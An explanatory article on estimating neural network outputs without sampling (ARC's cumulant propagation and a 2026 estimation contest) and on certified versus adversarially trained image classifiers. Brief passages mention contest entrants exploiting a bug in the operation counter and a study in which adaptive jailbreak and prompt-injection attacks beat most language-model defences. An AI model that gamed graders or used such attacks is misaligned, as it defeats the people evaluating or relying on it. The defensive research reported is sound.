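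The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator G that does at least as well by reasoning about the network. For any weights θ, there must be an explanation π, a string at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G takes at most a constant number of times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]
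3. G is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over random values of c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The input c prevents π from simply stating the answer. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, too many for π to list, so it has to describe the network's structure instead.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. A rough calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, which takes about 10,000 random samples to notice. If only the first ten bits affect the output and π includes this fact, G can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average. If G has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that G can match sampling. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better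 on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator derives a network's average output from its structure, while a sampler extrapolates from the inputs it tried. Suppose that, by a rough argument, a network with n input bits should output 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, keeping the estimate of 0 for the other inputs because it has found no structural reason for them to behave like the tested ones. As a rule of thumb, ARC suggests checking whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, though it says this isn't entirely correct.

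ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over every N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, or "cumulative squared error", which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is true for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, that mechanistic estimators can match sampling, remains open.

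### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's main method for random networks is cumulant propagation, which applies to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of an MLP computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Take one neuron whose weighted sum z follows a standard normal distribution. The average output of its ReLU is

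∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The calculation needs no samples, while random sampling would need about 21,000 draws to reach a standard error of 1%. A similar integral gives an output variance of 0.341.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives y = a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of two independent neurons like the first. The mean of y is 0, its variance is 2 × 0.341 = 0.682, and its standard deviation is 0.826. If y were normally distributed, the average after the second ReLU would be 0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because y isn't normally distributed, since both neurons output zero a quarter of the time, making y exactly zero.

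The error shrinks quickly as the layer gets wider, because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal. If y combined 100 such pairs of neurons, the same formula would give a value only about 0.05% too high.

In a real network, neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated. Cumulants describe these correlations and any departure from a normal distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skewness, including joint skewness among three different neurons. All cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution.

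The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and then works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. For standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step introduces no new error.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the cumulants of the outputs using a series of polynomials suited to normal distributions, and drop the terms beyond the chosen order.
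4. Repeat until the last layer, then report the means.

Raising K improves accuracy on wide networks but takes a lot of computation. A layer with 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting each ordering separately. ARC reduced the computation by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form that each step preserves.

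### How far ahead of sampling?

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC's researchers prove that the compressed version beats random sampling on sufficiently wide networks. For a fixed number of layers and a width of n, the time needed to reach a squared error of about ε² grows as

sampling: n²/ε²  cumulant propagation: n/ε²

The advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width. The theorem requires ε² to be at most roughly 1/n², and it covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs. It also doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the advantage appears.

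The team tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion random samples per network for the ground truth. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had roughly 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on random inputs by a factor of 1 to 10.

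ARC conjectures that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At third order (K = 3), going from 4 layers to 32 at width 256 would multiply this bound by 512.

The gains are in the number of arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center says its algorithms often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy on real hardware, because it made no serious attempt to optimise them.

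The researchers also estimated how often a rare event occurred in networks with four hidden layers of width 256. The event was a neuron's weighted sum in the last hidden layer exceeding 3. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events with a probability of around two in a million, which that many samples would usually miss, its typical error was under 30%. It remained more accurate than the other methods until the probability fell to roughly one in 50 million. This test was much easier than Wu and Hilton's test on trained language models, because the events had a simple definition and the weights were random.

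In another experiment, a small student network was trained to imitate a random network by adjusting the student's weights to lower a mechanistic estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. The student was only eight neurons wide, and the method's guarantees apply only before training starts.

### A contest that allowed any method

ARC then launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in mid-2026 to invite others to improve on its algorithms. It ran the challenge with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely.

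In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output when the inputs are standard normal. The grader compares the final layer's estimates with averages from a very large random sample. It also counts arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. If the program exceeds its computing limit on a network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

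The score, where lower is better, is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with any share below 10% counting as 10%. For random sampling, halving the number of samples doubles the squared error and halves the share of the budget used, so the score stays about the same. To beat random sampling, an entrant has to get more accuracy from each operation.

The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers and $50,000 in prizes. The new compute budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

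### Well-chosen inputs beat analysis at 32 layers

AIcrowd later confirmed that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Most of the public detail comes from two surveys of other entrants' write-ups, which a participant compiled with help from an LLM. The first, *A technique census of Phase 1*, appeared on 13 August 2026. The second, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), updated it five days later. Many entrants kept their methods secret. According to the first survey, one entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

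Several of the leading published entries replaced random inputs with a carefully chosen set. The contest's networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every output. Entrants could therefore account exactly for the length of the input vector and only had to choose its direction. One popular choice, named after the Kerdock codes used in error correction, combines 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions with their opposites, for a total of 66,048. Any two directions from different sets are about 86 or 94 degrees apart, which spreads them very evenly.

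skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports that this approach scored 4.2 times better than the random sampling reference. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the gain came from using less computation. The same inputs work for every network, so choosing them doesn't require reading the weights. Nor is this a search, because nothing steers the inputs towards a failure.

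The Kerdock inputs also show that the word "mechanistic" is unclear. They can be fixed in advance, without randomness, so a method that uses them could pass ARC's rule of thumb. But the method still runs the network on many inputs and assumes that they represent the rest.

One entrant proved that, in an idealised model of very wide networks with 32 layers, the Kerdock set is almost as good as any fixed set of that size can be (described by jamesrahenry). If every input has a fixed, non-negative weight in the average, no other set of that size can reduce the theoretical error measure by more than about 0.023%. A much better method would have to adapt to the particular network or give some inputs negative weights.

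Cumulant propagation lost most of its advantage in deeper networks. The first survey says a participant called kwon tested ARC's third-order method at width 256. The gain from using it fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable, though the survey doesn't state the baseline for these figures. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 32 layers on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Errors in the estimated means were the main problem, because each layer passed them on almost unchanged while adding its own.

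These errors were also hard to correct. Errors in different layers partly cancelled out, so fixing one could make the final answer worse. Another participant found that multiplying the second-order method's estimates by 0.992 cut its squared error by about two-thirds. This correction made the method as accurate as the full third-order method with one five-hundredth of the compute, but nobody could derive the 0.992 from theory.

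The most accurate mechanistic entry in the surveys came from Team Puffi. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* (2026) describes it as a change to how ARC's algorithm simplifies the distribution after each layer, with some fitted coefficients. It approximates the fourth-order cumulants using at most four patterns per layer. jamesrahenry reports that it had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method. But on the same 30 networks, its error was still 7.94 times that of the Kerdock inputs.

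Two other approaches had larger errors. *Phase 1 write-up* (2026) describes a version of cumulant propagation with calibrated corrections. It scored better than Team Puffi's entry because it used much less computation. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026), keenanpepper trained a model on data from about 500,000 random networks to predict how the distribution changes from layer to layer. All three entries scored worse than plain random sampling.

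### Using analysis to improve sampling

Analysis was more useful when combined with sampling. Team SOX's program first estimated each neuron's distribution, which took little compute, and used the estimates to sort the neurons. It could skip neurons that almost never fired. Neurons that were almost always on were simple to calculate, because a ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged. The program concentrated its sampling on the rest.

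Another approach uses analysis to correct the sampled average. Suppose a neuron in an early layer averages 0.52 over the sampled inputs, but analysis puts its true average at 0.50. If a final output usually rises half as much as this neuron does, the output's sampled average is probably 0.01 too high, so the program subtracts 0.01. Statisticians call the early neuron a control variate.

In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), Team Puffi combined a correction of this kind with structured inputs. According to jamesrahenry, the program analysed the first nine layers and used the result to correct a run on the Kerdock inputs. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%) and improved the estimates on 34 of 50 networks.

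How much the correction helps depends on how accurate the analysis behind it is. Another entrant, mliston, found that with the true averages, correcting at a deeper layer always helped more, and a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the error. With averages from ordinary analysis, going deeper made the results worse because the analysis is less accurate in deeper layers, even though those layers predict the output better.

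The table compares the published results, with errors and scores in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Entry | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Random sampling | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard | Kerdock inputs | 2.42 | 1.55 |
| Team SOX | Sampling guided by analysis | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, hybrid | Kerdock inputs corrected by analysis | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Modified cumulant propagation | 26.6 | 16.5 |
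| *Phase 1 write-up* | Calibrated cumulant propagation | 58.9 | 9.97 |
| keenanpepper | Learned propagation | 150 | 19.5 |

### The entries at the top

For a while, two unexplained entries were far ahead of the rest, with scores of about 0.001 and 0.015 in the table's units. Their errors were close to the sampling noise in the grader's reference values. jamesrahenry reports that both entries disappeared, with no technical explanation, when AIcrowd recalculated the public scores at the end of Phase 1. One of their authors reappeared with an ordinary score of 1.34.

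The reason for the removal is unclear. ARC had warned from the start that entrants could hack the program that counted operations. mliston also found a bug that made the program count only about half the computation required by one operation, and disclosed that their own best public score relied on it.

The entry that then took first place had a score of 0.18 and about a fifth of the Kerdock set's error. Its author hadn't published the method when jamesrahenry wrote the update. Based on how much compute the entry uses, jamesrahenry guesses that it runs the network on structured inputs and weights them differently for each network. In another entrant's experiment, using the true answers to choose such input weights removed most of the error, but nobody had published a way to choose them without the answers.

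### Wider, shallower networks reversed the result

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of layers to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, matching ARC's successful tests with four layers of 256 neurons. The larger budget still allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

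The most detailed public account is *Everything we tried* (2026) by 504aldo, a solo entrant who was about tenth on the provisional leaderboard. 504aldo measured a score of about 1,200 × 10⁻⁹ for pure sampling and 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for a third-order version of cumulant propagation, a more than 200-fold improvement. An LLM wrote the code and the research log under 504aldo's direction, but the contest's grader scored the submitted versions.

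ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget on these networks, so much of the work went into making it more efficient. The table shows the main stages, with errors and scores in units of 10⁻⁹.

| Version | Squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's second-order example | 3,930 | 2% | 393 |
| Third-order | 44.6 | 50% | 22.2 |
| Approximate fourth-order terms added | 22.6 | 49% | 11.1 |
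| Cheaper calculation, similar accuracy | 21.3 | 25% | 5.4 |

ARC's second-order example was less accurate than sampling with the full compute budget, but it scored about three times better because it used so much less compute. The third-order version was far more accurate than this baseline and also used less compute.

504aldo found in the data that most of the fourth-order terms were nearly proportional to the covariances, but couldn't explain why. The program relies on this pattern, using one constant per layer fitted on eight networks. This version therefore isn't derived purely from the weights, although it takes no samples when it estimates a new network.

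Combining analysis with sampling had worked well in Phase 1 but no longer helped, because the analysis was now so accurate that the sampled runs mostly added noise. 504aldo calculated that control variates would need to cut the sampling variance by a factor of at least 33 to be worthwhile, but the best achievable factor was 1.5.

The leaders had lower error than 504aldo and used less of the budget, and 504aldo didn't know how they did it. One leader had a squared error of 17.1 × 10⁻⁹ while using 16% of the budget. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking depends on running each team's chosen entry on new networks. A participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but official results for either phase did not seem to be public by early December.

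### The step to trained networks

Phase 2 still used random weights, and cumulant propagation depends on that randomness. It assumes that the activations are nearly normal, with small corrections that matter less at higher orders. Training could make a particular high-order correction important, for example by producing a neuron that fires only when five others fire together. A layer of 1,024 neurons contains about nine trillion groups of five, so the algorithm can't track them all.

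The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use an explanation, updated at every training step, to choose which corrections the estimator tracks. One idea is to find a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network could begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights. The structure that matters might then be in the output of that function rather than in the weights.

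ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. For these networks, the explanation can include precomputed tables that describe the trained function. By late 2025, ARC had worked out how to obtain the tables but not how to use them efficiently in every case.

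## Why do certified defences trail adversarial training on image classifiers?

Researchers have compared search and proof most thoroughly on image classifiers, where they can try both on the same network and pictures. The subject began with adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get them wrong. Adversarial training, which trains a network on such inputs, gives much higher accuracy than certified defences, both on ordinary pictures and under attack, but almost none of that accuracy is guaranteed.

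### Training against the worst change

Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures in ten categories, such as cats and ships, with 10,000 test pictures. Each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the standard rule, an attacker may change every number by up to 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

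Robust training tries to solve a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the picture and L is the loss. The max selects the change that raises the loss most on each picture, and the min selects the weights that give the lowest loss under those changes.

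Nobody can compute the max exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it works as follows:

1. Start with a small random change to every number in the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising each number would raise or lower the loss.
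3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than 8 away from its original value, move it back to the limit. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of ten rounds.

For example, suppose a number starts at 100 and the random change takes it to 103. If the gradient always points towards a higher value, the next three rounds take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection moves it back to 108.

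Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. The ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. PGD can also miss the worst change allowed, because it may stop at one that is worse only than changes similar to it.

### Proof with intervals

The simplest certificates come from interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of every neuron's possible values layer by layer. The ranges become too wide because intervals ignore how neurons are related. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons both compute ReLU(x), which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other:

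ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0

The difference between the two neurons is always 0. But interval arithmetic records only that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so it gives the difference a range of [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], as if the two neurons could take different values at the same time.

This can prevent certification. For example, if the correct label's score is ReLU(x) + 0.6 and another label's is ReLU(x), the correct label always wins by 0.6. But the interval bound allows the correct label to lose by 0.4, so it can't certify the prediction.

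Tighter methods track some of the relationships. DeepZ, for example, bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines, here 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. When it subtracts one ReLU from the other, the 0.5x terms cancel, so the difference must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The correct label now wins by at least 0.1, which is enough for a certificate.

Modern verifiers combine bounds like these with branch and bound. They pick a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, split the problem into those two cases, and bound each one. They keep splitting until they have proved every case, found a failure or run out of time. In the example, both neurons output 0 if x is negative and x if it is positive, so linear bounds give a difference of exactly 0 in each case. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and 30 of them can produce about a billion.

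### Proof with noise

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many copies of a picture with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than R can alter the output:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. The radius is a total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 numbers on the 0-to-1 scale.

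The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original picture, and an attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, the attacker moves it straight towards a flat boundary beyond which the classifier gives a different label. If 99% of the cloud starts on the top label's side, its centre is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the boundary. The top label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary.

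In practice p isn't known exactly, so the certificate depends on random sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If the bound is below 0.5, the classifier gives no answer. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is only about 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to 1.60 at a noise level of 0.5. Doubling that radius without adding noise would take about 90 billion copies.

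A certificate for total distance also converts poorly into one for the standard CIFAR-10 rule, which lets an attacker change every number by up to 8/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) mentions the usual conversion, which relies on inequalities between the two measures of change. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a total distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 5/255 to every number. Randomised smoothing is therefore most useful when the rule limits total distance, and the best results at 8/255 come from other methods.

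### The scores on CIFAR-10

Researchers report three scores for each classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack, usually AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change would alter the label. The true robust accuracy lies between the attacked and certified scores, because an attack may miss a change that alters the label, and a verifier may fail to find a proof even when no such change exists.

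The highest accuracies under attack come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers mainly by that measure. When *VanillaBench* compared the leaderboard's models in July 2026, a large network called MeanSparse was in first place. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared a range of adversarial and certified methods on equal terms in *CTBENCH*, using each to train the same seven-layer network and tuning them all carefully. Melis and colleagues later used the CTBENCH software to test their own certified method, AD-CERT.

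The highest certified accuracies come from SortNet, which *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced. In SortNet, no label's score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the leading label's score can fall by at most 8/255 and a rival's can rise by at most 8/255, so the attacker can't overturn a lead of more than 16/255. Checking the lead takes a single run of the network. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) improved SortNet by training it on extra pictures from an image generator.

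The table gives each score as a percentage at 8/255. A dash means that the source does not give the score.

| Classifier | Source | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, large network | *VanillaBench* | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
| Large adversarially trained network | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 | – |
| Small network, PGD training | Mao and colleagues | 78.7 | 35.9 | about 0 |
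| Small network, stronger adversarial training (EDAC) | Mao and colleagues | 79.0 | 42.5 | about 0 |
| Small network, interval training | Mao and colleagues | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| Small network, attacks and intervals (MTL-IBP) | Mao and colleagues | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| Small network, AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
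| SortNet with generated pictures | *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* | 54.8 | – | 41.8 |

### Two separate gaps

Certified classifiers do worse under attack. SortNet's attacked accuracy can't be higher than its clean accuracy of 54.8%, so it trails MeanSparse by at least 20 percentage points. However, much of this difference comes from the size of the networks and the amount of training data. On the same small network, MTL-IBP and PGD training have almost identical attacked accuracy, and the best adversarial method is only about six points ahead of the best certified one. Mao and colleagues used different attacks on the two groups but found the attacks about equally strong. The gap on the small network is much larger for unaltered images, where adversarial training gets about 79% right and the best certified methods about 54%.

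Verifiers can also rarely certify adversarially trained networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a verifier on an adversarially trained network for up to ten minutes per image. The network kept 41.6% accuracy on the full test set under attack by AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first 500 images. In a similar test by Mao and colleagues, a verifier spent 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images without completing a proof.

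With MTL-IBP, the attacked and certified scores differ by only 0.6 points, so for about 60 of the 10,000 test pictures, nobody has found either a failure or a proof of robustness. For the small network with the stronger adversarial training, there are more than 4,000 such pictures. That network could be the more robust of the two, as its attacked accuracy suggests, or much less robust. Results from newer attacks give some reason to trust that accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues note that AutoAttack, which was developed after PGD, typically lowers accuracy by only about one point more than a 40-step PGD attack.

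Both gaps depend on how much each pixel can change. At 2/255, AD-CERT guarantees 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PGD training gets 72.4% under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, certified training roughly matches adversarial training. Even when every pixel can change by 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, AD-CERT guarantees 94.0%, slightly above the 93.8% that PGD training gets under attack, though the stronger adversarial method gets 95.0%. Verifiers also succeed more often on adversarially trained networks when the changes are small. At 1/255, De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of the pictures it tried from TinyImageNet, a larger set.

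### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Interval training lowers the highest loss that the interval bounds allow, so the network has to keep its answer stable even for combinations of values that no real image could produce. This makes the intervals tighter but also rules out many accurate networks. According to earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues, the intervals' excess width grows exponentially with network depth, which makes deep networks hard to train this way.

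Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds usually make the trained network worse, even though they seem like the obvious solution. They measured the tightness of five methods by how many images each could certify on an ordinary MNIST network as the allowed change to each image grew. They then trained new networks with each method.

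| Method | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy on MNIST (%) | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | Ran out of memory |

The tighter methods must be failing because training can't find good weights for them. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best possible weights, a method whose bounds are always at least as tight as another's could never do worse. The bounds from hBox are always at least as tight as interval bounds, but training with hBox gave worse networks.

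They identify two properties that make training harder. The first is that some bounds jump suddenly as the weights change. For example, suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either 0 or x + w, depending on which line fits better overall. While w is at or below 0, CROWN uses 0 and also gives a bound of 1. When w rises just above 0, it switches to x + w and the bound falls to almost 0. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop, so training can cross it and fail to recover.

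Other bounds are continuous but depend on the weights in a very complicated way. When the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials, with a worst-case degree of 60,000 in a network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer. Such functions can have many places where training gets stuck short of a good solution.

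Jovanović and colleagues couldn't say how much each property contributes. They also tried to repair the tighter methods, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports some success with smoothing the loss, but Mao and colleagues still describe intervals as the most effective bounds for training.

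Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so the difficulty may lie in training rather than in what certifiable networks can represent. But the proof doesn't show that a network of practical size would be enough. De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at a perturbation size of 8/255, where SortNet, which has a different design, does much better.

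Certified defences have also gained less from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues reached their 73.7% by training a large network on 500 million pictures, mostly from an image generator. Generated pictures raised SortNet's certified accuracy by only 1.4 points. *LipNeXt* (2026), which uses a limit on total distance, extends certified networks to more than a billion parameters. As the networks grew further, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, so the researchers added generated pictures to the training data.

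### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so the most successful certified methods train on a mixture of the two. MTL-IBP does this directly:

loss = (1 − τ) × loss on the picture that PGD finds + τ × loss that the interval bound allows for

Setting τ to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. SABR runs PGD, then applies interval bounds to a small region around the image PGD finds. The smaller region gives narrower intervals, so the network loses less accuracy. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so their errors partly cancel.

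The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a separate verifier checks the network after training. Training only has to produce a network whose robustness the verifier can prove.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training had 67.5% clean accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, and the MTL-IBP mixture raised these to 78.8% and 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by almost six points but certified accuracy by only 0.1 points. Mao and colleagues also found that careful tuning removed much of the apparent advantage of newer methods, because earlier papers had compared them with poorly tuned versions of older ones.

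More recent methods borrow from search in another way, by training certifiable "student" networks to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". De Palma's students imitate the teacher's internal features. For perturbations of 8/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 54.1% to 55.2%, while the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. AD-CERT's students imitate the teacher's outputs on attacked images. Melis and colleagues found on TinyImageNet that reducing the weight on interval bounds initially improved clean, attacked and certified accuracy together. Below a certain weight, certified accuracy collapsed because the verifier could no longer complete its proofs.

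These methods have narrowed the gap mostly by making certified networks more accurate on unperturbed images. Certified accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 has hardly improved. SortNet's 2022 result is still well above the 35.8% that AD-CERT reached in 2026.

### Defences that passed weaker attacks

The case for search looks weaker when the comparison includes defences that only appeared to work. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers show that a defence resists known attacks, and a stronger or merely better-tuned attack later defeats it.

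The best-known example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the study's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

After that study, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the inventors had tried to use adaptive attacks. An inventor may design an attack that doesn't target the defence's weakest point, or stop the attack too early.

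Standardised attacks have made such mistakes harder to overlook. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which almost every defence had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than its original paper had reported. Its leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because new defences might be tuned to resist AutoAttack in particular.

Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads). Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

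In each case, researchers exposed the false claims with stronger search rather than proof. A verifier would have been little help with the image defences because it usually can't certify adversarially trained networks either, so a failure to certify would not have shown which networks were vulnerable.

On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse's score of 75.3% could fall if someone finds a better attack, while SortNet's 41.8% can't fall as long as the proof and the software that checks it are correct. But a new attack would have to make MeanSparse fail on another third of the test images before its score dropped below SortNet's guarantee. Years of stronger attacks haven't lowered the scores of adversarial training by that much.

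### Changes the proofs leave out

A certificate at 8/255 usually doesn't cover shifted or rotated pictures, because moving a picture sideways by even one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which changes its values by 255 when the certificate only allows 8. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work showing that shifts and rotations can fool leading classifiers. It also cites a study in which changing the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures, but not their brightness, could reduce a network's accuracy to below 10%. Developers can try to certify classifiers against some of these changes separately, but only the ones they anticipate.

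Certified accuracy counts only pictures that the classifier labels correctly, which testers can check because they know the right labels. In use, a developer can certify the classifier's answer for a new picture without knowing whether it is right. SortNet mislabels about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and some of those wrong answers may be certified.

Some changes within the limit should alter the label. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 pictures their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Using answers from three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and that some of these showed a different one. Excluding those 727, the network's accuracy would be 79.5%. A certificate for such a picture would guarantee that the classifier keeps the original label even after the picture has come to look like something else. Bartoldson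 and colleagues estimate that people would also get only about 90% of attacked pictures right, so neither adversarial training nor certification should be expected to reach 100% at 8/255.

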